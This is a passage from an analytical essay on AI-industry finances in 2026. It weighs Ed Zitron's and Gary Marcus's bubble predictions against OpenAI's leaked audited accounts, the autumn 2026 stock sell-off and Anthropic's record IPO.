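Zitron had earlier questioned a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that revenue for 2025 would be "well more" than $13 billion. In *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*, he estimated that the company had brought in about $8 billion by the end of September. The audited figure for the year was $13.07 billion, so revenue did pass $13 billion, but only slightly. Zitron's estimate may still have been fairly accurate, since OpenAI's sales were rising quickly at the end of the year.

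The audited figure became public because somebody leaked it to Zitron.

### The leaked accounts

Zitron told his readers that a source had brought him a story that would "possibly burst the AI bubble". In June 2026 he published *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, based on OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) reports that he had shared the figures with the *Financial Times*, which confirmed them with people familiar with the matter.

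| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| Administration | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Net loss before outside owners' share | 8.84 | 60.35 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 5.09 | 38.53 |

The "nearly 8X" in Zitron's headline is the ratio of the two figures in the bottom row. The operating loss grew by a factor of 2.4, and most of the difference between the two multiples comes from one accounting charge of $41.55 billion.

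OpenAI took that charge in the year it changed from a nonprofit structure to a for-profit company. Some of its investors had held rights that could turn into shares, which accountants treat as a debt at their current value. Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for such a right and the company's valuation then triples. The right is now worth $3 billion, so the company records a $2 billion loss, although it has spent no cash. A large part of OpenAI's reported loss for 2025 therefore reflects a rise in what investors thought the company was worth.

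OpenAI's operating loss of $20.92 billion plus the $41.55 billion charge comes to $62.47 billion, and interest and smaller items reduce that to $60.35 billion. Outside investors owned part of the business, so the accounts assign $17.87 billion and $3.95 billion of the loss to them, which leaves $38.53 billion. This last step only divides the costs among the owners, although Zitron describes it as removing them.

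According to Asianet Newsable, the *Financial Times* also reported a loss of $8 billion, which excludes restructuring and other non-cash items. That is close to the $9 billion loss OpenAI had told investors to expect, as Fortune reported in 2025. The $8 billion figure makes OpenAI's finances look better than they are, because paying staff in shares dilutes existing shareholders even if it uses no cash. The operating loss is the best figure for judging Zitron's argument.

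The accounts didn't set off a crash. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, called the numbers bad but thought they mostly confirmed what people already believed. Zitron complained about this sort of reaction, saying he had finally produced proof of the losses and people looked for any excuse to ignore it.

### Does OpenAI lose money on each customer?

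OpenAI's revenue exceeded the direct cost of serving its customers by $1.05 billion in 2024 and $5.57 billion in 2025, and its gross margin rose from 28% to 43%. Lovely argues that this refutes Zitron's central claim, and he is right about the claim as Zitron had worded it. Even if OpenAI had spent its entire research budget on inference, the total would have been only about twice its revenue, the bottom of the range Zitron gave the podcast.

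The heavy Codex users Zitron cites are real, but they aren't evidence about the average user. Piper compares them to the hungriest guests at an all-you-can-eat restaurant, who can cost more than they pay without ruining the owner.

The margin matters because a company with a positive margin can in principle grow until it covers its other costs, while one that loses money on each sale moves closer to bankruptcy as it sells more. OpenAI's research, marketing and administration cost $26.48 billion in 2025. At a 43% margin, it would have needed about $62 billion of revenue to cover them, nearly five times its actual revenue, assuming those costs didn't rise.

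OpenAI's costs grew by a factor of 2.7 between 2024 and 2025, while its revenue grew by a factor of 3.5. It lost $2.37 for every dollar of revenue in 2024 and $1.60 in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it lost about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion, or $1.35 per dollar, based on figures in Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (2026). Its losses are therefore shrinking relative to revenue but still growing in total.

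Zitron answers that training is a cost of staying in business, so it belongs with the cost of serving customers. Lovely says this changes the standard mid-argument. One of his readers replied that Zitron had made the point many times, and that a lab that stopped training would have nothing to protect it from competitors.

This argument is better than the one about the average user. A lab has to keep training or lose its customers to rivals, so it has to pay for training every year. But training costs don't rise with each new customer, as inference costs do, because a lab can serve ten times as many customers with the same model. If research counts as a cost of serving customers, OpenAI's gross margin was minus 183% in 2024 and minus 104% in 2025, which is terrible but improving.

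### Whether GPT-5 paid for itself

The seriousness of the training bill depends on how long a model earns money before a better one replaces it. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated this for GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a study for Epoch AI that predates the leak. They counted all of OpenAI's sales between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and GPT-5.2's in December.

Revenue over those four months was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, leaving a gross profit of $2 billion. Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that. OpenAI had also spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before GPT-5's release. At $500 million of gross profit a month, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to repay that sum instead of the four it had.

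Epoch AI acknowledges that its choice of four months of research is somewhat arbitrary, and some of that work also helped later models. It also discloses commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its conclusion is still awkward for both sides of the dispute, because GPT-5 earned money in use but didn't recoup its development costs. Piper thinks Zitron could have built a strong case on this finding, but can't use it while he insists that the companies lose money on everything.

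### Free users and marketing

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and the 43% margin would mean much less if it left out the cost of serving them. Lovely quotes a report in *The Information* that OpenAI includes free users in its cost of revenue, but Sevilla and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had put some of the cost of serving free users under marketing in early 2025, because the marketing figure had jumped.

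In the leaked accounts, OpenAI's expenses with Microsoft, its main supplier of computing that year, included $6.05 billion under cost of revenue and $527 million under marketing. Moving all of the $527 million into cost of revenue would reduce the margin from 43% to 39%. This suggests that OpenAI recorded fairly little inference spending as marketing, but it isn't conclusive because OpenAI had other suppliers.

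Zitron had earlier reported, from other leaked figures, that OpenAI spent $2.9 billion on inference in one quarter of 2025 and $3.6 billion in another. Those two quarters total $6.5 billion, more than the $6.05 billion that the accounts give for the whole year. If both sets of figures are right, OpenAI also records some inference as research. That could be proper, since researchers run models to test them and to produce training data, but it gives Zitron some reason to doubt the margin.

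OpenAI's marketing spending is a problem even if it includes no inference costs. In 2025 OpenAI spent $5.73 billion on sales and marketing, slightly more than its gross profit of $5.57 billion. The same was true in 2024. Some of Lovely's readers objected that he had ignored the cost of winning customers, and they have a point. If customers stay for years, the spending will pay off, but if they leave whenever a rival releases a better model, OpenAI will have to keep paying to win them back.

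### Luu's audit of the predictions

Later in 2026 the programmer and blogger Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, checked how Zitron's forecasts had turned out. He asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions, without specifying whether they should be right or wrong, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He dropped predictions he thought ChatGPT had misread, and those that nobody could disprove or that were bound to come true. Of the rest, he graded only those whose outcome was known.

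Three of the misses are clear:

- In a November 2024 talk, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. In 2025 Meta's revenue rose by 22%, Microsoft's by 17% and Google's by 15%, and all three grew faster in the first half of 2026.
- Zitron said that Google's target of 500 million Gemini users by the end of 2025 was so unrealistic that its chief executive should be fired. Gemini reached 750 million.
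- He said that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had no realistic buyer. SpaceX bought it for $60 billion. A price paid in the middle of a boom may turn out to be foolish, but there was a buyer.

Luu was fairer about another forecast, that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. A Reddit user had counted it as a failure because OpenAI didn't collapse. Luu pointed out that it came true because OpenAI did raise more money, but he thinks it was almost uninformative. OpenAI itself expected to spend more than it earned, and any company in that position has to find money or close.

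Luu is hostile to Zitron, calling much of his work nonsense, and he writes that his own post almost certainly contains errors. He has corrected one, after a reader pointed out that Zitron probably meant GPT-4.5, not GPT-5 as Luu had assumed. The predictions, which ChatGPT chose, may not be representative. Because Luu left out forecasts that hadn't resolved, his audit can't test the claim that OpenAI's failure would spread to its suppliers. It's better evidence that Zitron is overconfident, since someone who calls a target absurd enough to fire a chief executive over should almost never see it beaten by half.

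Zitron has answered some of these criticisms in general terms. Piper had doubted that Zitron tests the tools he writes about. In *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (August 2026), he says he sometimes tries them, and that one helped him fix an add-on for his son's copy of Minecraft. He concedes that language models can speed up small tasks, but says their cost is inexcusable. This position is very different from saying that the technology had peaked in 2024, and it's easier to defend.

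In *AI Is Slowing Down* (June 2026), Zitron complained that people are "a little flippant about what has to happen for me to be wrong". He thinks AI needs at least $3 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030, partly because companies have planned 190 gigawatts of data centers at $80–100 billion per gigawatt. He puts the total at between $9.5 trillion and $15 trillion, but it is actually between $15 trillion and $19 trillion, so he understated his own case. The bigger problem is that developers will probably never build many of these data centers, as he often argues himself. Piper had pointed out this tension in April, noting that if much of the construction doesn't happen, there is less of it to pay for. Delays can still ruin a company that has already borrowed, but they make the $3 trillion target much less relevant.

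### OpenAI in December 2026

Lovely's answer to Zitron relies on growth, and OpenAI's growth has just paused. Its annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before and about 20% below the company's target, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Revenue had grown by about 50% from the second quarter to the third, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

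Two months is a short time, and a weak model release may explain much of it. Huxiu's Chinese-language *OpenAI Is Trapped in Growth* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT, and that advertising brings in $3 billion a year at the current rate. OpenAI says that its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter. But it has told investors that total revenue will triple to about $105 billion in 2027. To reach that, revenue would have to average more than twice November's rate throughout 2027.

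OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If most of that is cash, OpenAI could keep going for about three years at this rate, which makes a sudden collapse unlikely. But Zitron's chain of failures could still start later, because the largest payments to Oracle and the others are still to come.

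OpenAI is finding it harder to raise more money. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* that in September the company was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. It has since cut its target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and has secured about $11 billion. It has also postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027, and two investors told the *Financial Times* that it might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improves quickly.

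## Announcements that the bubble is bursting, and the markets of autumn 2026

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and Marcus announced that the bubble had popped. OpenAI's trouble raising money came at the end of that autumn. Marcus and Zitron had both said similar things before. Marcus thinks timing is the hard part of predicting a crash, because prices fall only when investors notice the poor economics. He compares investors to Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon character who runs off a cliff and falls only when he notices, and he admits that he "couldn't really say" when that would happen.

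### The calls before the autumn

- In July 2024, Zitron wrote that generative AI was at or past its peak. Models improved and sales grew for the next two years.
- Around the end of March 2025, Marcus wrote that the deflation of the bubble "may have already started". He pointed to a 17.75% fall in Nvidia's shares since January and to signs that Microsoft was pulling out of data center contracts. Nvidia recovered, and by October 2026 its market value was close to $6 trillion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026).
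- In September 2025, Marcus called the excitement about Oracle's deal with OpenAI "peak bubble". By November 16, 2026, Oracle's shares had fallen about 61% since that post, by Marcus's own figure. On December 4 they hit their lowest price in more than three years, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports.
- On January 16, 2026, Zitron published *This Is Worse Than The Dot Com Bubble* (2026). The title makes a claim about the size of the bubble and gives no date for its end. The main American share indexes reached new records almost nine months later.
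- In June 2026, Zitron suggested that his story about OpenAI's accounts might burst the bubble. It didn't.
- On June 17, 2026, Stan (2026), in *Marcus warns OpenAI IPO could sink AI supply chain*, reported Marcus's warning that a poor stock market listing for OpenAI would hurt Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave, because their share prices assumed that OpenAI would buy enormous amounts of computing. OpenAI later postponed the listing, and all three companies' shares fell that autumn.
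- On August 24, 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Two ways it might all fall apart*, wrote that he still expected a collapse "sooner or later", perhaps suddenly and perhaps as "a slow fizzle". The market peaked six weeks later.

The Oracle call was the best of these, because anyone who sold Oracle that month avoided a heavy loss. But for AI shares in general, "peak bubble" was about 13 months early. The August forecast came closest to the peak, but it had no date and allowed for both a fast and a slow collapse, so it deserves little credit for timing.

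In *Bursting Bubbles* (2026), Zitron complains that people who call a bubble early are told that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". His complaint is fair when the argument is about economics, since an unsound company can survive for years if investors keep giving it money. It's a weaker defense of posts like Marcus's in March 2025, which used that week's news as evidence that the end had begun.

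### From the October peak to the November sell-off

On October 6, 2026, the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, closed at a record 7,818.93. The Nasdaq Composite, which contains more technology companies, closed at a record 27,599.79. But Xinhua reported that 30-year Treasury yields were near their highest since 2002, which made borrowing expensive, and quoted a UBS executive who said that fewer companies were driving the rally.

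Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3. Two days later, shares in companies tied to data centers plunged, according to the Associated Press's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) attributed the month's losses to fears of tougher AI regulation and expectations that interest rates would stay high.

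Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia the following week, after reports about his personal conduct, including an alleged relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that she would probably rein in the company's investments in AI startups and computing deals.

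This mattered because Nvidia had begun financing its own customers, so a fairly small cut in its investments could cause a much larger fall in spending on chips. Suppose a neocloud wants $10 billion of chips, and banks will lend it $8 billion if somebody else puts up the other $2 billion and takes the first losses. If Nvidia refuses to provide that $2 billion and nobody takes its place, the neocloud loses the loan as well, and Nvidia loses $10 billion of sales.

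Marcus was making this argument on CNBC on November 12 when the channel interrupted him with news that Nscale, a neocloud, was in trouble because it had taken on too many commitments. In the next day's post about the "unraveling", he also shared a quotation attributed to Bloomberg about banks dumping AI loans and buyers of technology bonds refusing to take more. He noted that Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% over six months, Oracle's 35% and CoreWeave's 54%. He thought this looked like a bubble popping, but admitted that he "could once again be wrong" and that the high valuations had "persisted a *lot* longer than I expected".

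Marcus went further on November 16 in *Game over, man?*, subtitled "Sure looks like the bubble has finally popped". He quoted the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had written that Huang's downfall was the end of the AI bubble, among other things.

Marcus attributed the fall partly to "the Huang Affair and the Blue Wave" (the Democrats' victory). Neither is part of his argument that unreliable models and the lack of a moat keep profits low. A scandal or an election can lower a sound company's share price as well as expose a weak company, so the November losses are only partial evidence for his explanation. The worry about loans is closer to what he and Zitron had predicted.

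The worst day was November 20. The S&P 500 fell 3.7%, the Nasdaq fell 5.28%, and Nvidia lost 14%, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). The S&P 500 had now fallen seven days in a row, its longest losing streak since 2020. Some people on Wall Street were calling the selling panic, according to Lichtenberg's *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (2026). In *Rick on CNN* (2026), Newman calculated that since October 6 the S&P 500 had fallen nearly 12% and semiconductor shares 38%, while the Nasdaq was 18% below its peak.

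That same day, Zitron wrote that the bubble "is yet to burst" but was clearly on its way. He was more cautious than Marcus. The two were probably looking for different signs, because Marcus was judging by share prices, while Zitron predicts a chain of failures that starts when OpenAI runs out of money.

### The recovery and the December fall

Nvidia reinstated Huang on November 23. The board cited input from the American government and said his return posed no national security risk, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (November 2026). That week was the market's best in more than a year, according to Troise (2026) in *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*, but Reuters noted that November was still shaping up to be the worst since 2008 for both indexes.

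| Close | S&P 500 | Below October 6 | Nasdaq | Below October 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 6 | 7,818.93 | | 27,599.79 | |
| November 27 | 7,298.34 | 6.7% | 24,129.50 | 12.6% |
| December 1 | 7,404.20 | 5.3% | 24,800.05 | 10.1% |
| December 4 | 7,297.07 | 6.7% | 24,186.78 | 12.4% |

Huang's return weakened one of Marcus's reasons for expecting a collapse. Marcus had argued that Kress might refuse to rescue companies such as Nscale, which Huang would have rescued, but she was in charge for less than two weeks. Huang may still have to be more careful with Nvidia's money than before. Senators questioned him on December 3 about Nvidia chips that had ended up in China, and Semafor reported the next day that Nvidia would probably miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report.

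Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reports that AI shares extended their recovery on December 1. They fell again on December 4, after news that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. Nvidia lost 7.8% and CoreWeave about 12%. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, had been up 15% in Tokyo that day but finished down 7%, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

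This was closer to what the critics had described than anything in November, because disappointing sales at one lab pushed down the shares of its suppliers and backers. But Nvidia's own problems explain part of the drop, and the losses were mostly in the technology sector. With an hour of trading left, more companies in the S&P 500 had risen than fallen. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat that day, Forlini reports, so investors didn't treat OpenAI's problem as a problem for every lab.

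### Is Anthropic profitable?

Anthropic is the best test of whether an AI lab can cover its costs, because it had to publish detailed accounts before it sold shares to the public in November. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) collects press reports on the filing. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.24 billion, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, and a net loss of $104 billion.

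Most of that loss was a non-cash charge on notes that investors could exchange for shares, similar to the charge that inflated OpenAI's loss for 2025. Such adjustments made up $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year.

The operating loss for that half was $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, or about four cents per dollar. By Anthropic's own adjusted measure, it had an operating profit of $1.6 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, concluded that "Anthropic is profitable". He cited a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half and pointed out that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

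Marcus disagreed. In *Just say no to Anthropic's IPO* (November 10, 2026), he wrote that the company had never made a profit, with the possible exception of one "anomalous, heavily subsidized quarter". By standard accounting, he is right about the first half as a whole. But a loss of four cents per dollar is close to breaking even, and OpenAI lost $1.35 per dollar in the third quarter. Anthropic's accounts make it hard to conclude that selling AI models is a hopeless business.

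Marcus's and Zitron's claims about how much Anthropic has promised to pay are better supported. Mowshowitz puts its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, Zitron at $895 billion, and Marcus at nearly $900 billion. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, or $68 billion a year, the commitments equal 12 or 13 years of revenue.

Anthropic's computing commitments look manageable if its revenue growth merely slows, but dangerous if it stops. Suppose the payments were $800 billion spread evenly over eight years, or $100 billion a year. If revenue grew by 10% a quarter, it would reach an annual rate of $100 billion within a year, only enough to pay for the computing. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would be short by at least $32 billion a year. Its cash would cover that gap for about four years, or less once it had paid its staff and other bills.

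Revenue rose 132% in the first quarter and 144% in the second, but only 47% in the third. In *Running Dry*, published on November 3, Zitron used spending data from Ramp, a corporate card company, to argue that growth was slowing by as much as another half in the fourth quarter. He predicted a liquidity crisis, in which Anthropic and the wider industry would lack the cash to pay their bills on time, and said that Anthropic would probably get a junk credit rating, which would make borrowing more expensive. Mowshowitz expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. The results for that quarter should show who was right about growth, but not whether a liquidity crisis will come later.

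Another weakness is that Anthropic's spending commitments last longer than its customers' commitments to it. Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, says that two clients provide almost a quarter of its revenue and that many of its top customers have no long-term contract. However, the number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in 12 months, which should make losing any one of them less serious. Terrats runs a company that builds products on Claude, and he is optimistic about the shares.

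### The flotation, and two ways to count the shares

On November 16, Marcus warned that Anthropic would not find it easy to sell its shares during "what looks like a crash of AI stocks." Three days later, the company sold them at $83 each and raised about $81 billion in the largest IPO on record. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at about $97, 17% above the offer price. That day, Marcus (2026) wrote in *It doesn't look Anthropic's IPO is going to save the tech industry* that the sale wouldn't rescue technology shares, and the next day's losses supported his prediction.

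By then Anthropic was trading at about $86, according to Nolan's *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (2026), and within a week it was below $83. Terrats reports that critics called the flotation a bust. The shares then rose as high as $123.20, and on December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price. International Business Times' *Anthropic Is Riding High On Wall Street After its IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic will soon join the Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies. An early gain doesn't prove much, because 11 of the 15 biggest American flotations since 2006 were below their offer price after a year. But the liquidity crisis Zitron predicts now looks further away for Anthropic, because it has raised a great deal of cash.

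News reports disagree about what the company is worth. Associated Press valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day, while *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) put it at just over $1.3 trillion. At $97 a share, the higher valuation implies about 18 billion shares and the lower one about 13 billion. The higher count probably includes shares that investors and staff are entitled to but don't yet hold, for example through convertible notes or options. Landymore's figure of $1.5 trillion at the offer price also implies about 18 billion shares.

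The choice of share count affects how accurate Marcus's forecast looks. He wrote on November 13 that Anthropic had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion and would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion. With 18 billion shares, it was worth almost exactly $1.5 trillion at the offer price and about $2.2 trillion by December 4. With 13 billion, it was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price and $1.6 trillion on December 4. Either way, during a period Marcus had described as the end of the bubble, Anthropic's value rose by 45% in just over two weeks.

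### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England has also raised concerns about AI debt. In its November 2026 Financial Stability Report, it called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, and said this makes stress in one area more likely to spread. It also found that share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, even after the autumn's falls, and depended on AI delivering the expected profits.

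Opaque financing can spread trouble even to sound companies. Suppose a bank has lent to five neoclouds and learns that one can't pay because OpenAI has cut its orders. If the bank can't tell how much the other four depend on OpenAI, it may stop lending to all of them, including one whose customers are financially healthy. That company then fails too if it needed a new loan to repay an old one. This resembles Zitron's chain of failures, though the Bank of England warned of a risk and didn't predict a collapse.

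Newman replies that the boom is unlike the one that ended in 2000, because the hyperscalers are profitable and the Nasdaq trades at about 28 times profits. Those profits make Amazon and Microsoft less likely to fail, but they give much less protection to Oracle's lenders or to CoreWeave. A profitable hyperscaler can also cut its chip orders in half and go on making money while its suppliers' shares collapse.

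A price of 28 times profits is not obviously cheap either. At that price, $100 of shares earns about $3.60 a year, while $100 of ten-year Treasury bonds pays about $5. Investors accept the lower figure because they expect profits to grow, and much of that growth has to come from AI.

### What would count as a crash

The falls in the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq up to November 20 were too small and too recent to count as a crash. The Nasdaq fell 78% in the dot-com bust and, according to Newman, took until 2015 to regain its peak. In 2026, it recovered almost a third of its losses within two weeks.

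The 38% fall in semiconductor shares was large enough to take seriously, but it was only six weeks old. If the shares were still down that much in late 2027, it would be reasonable to call it a crash, even if the rest of the market had recovered. Oracle already meets the standard for a single company, since its shares fell about 61% over 14 months and were still reaching new lows in December.

If OpenAI stopped paying Oracle, or if CoreWeave defaulted on its debts, that would be a crash regardless of how stock indexes moved that week. A disappointing listing for OpenAI or the failure of a small neocloud such as Nscale wouldn't be a crash by itself. Returns on new data centers could also fall below the cost of capital by mid-2027, as Chanos predicts, without any company going bankrupt.
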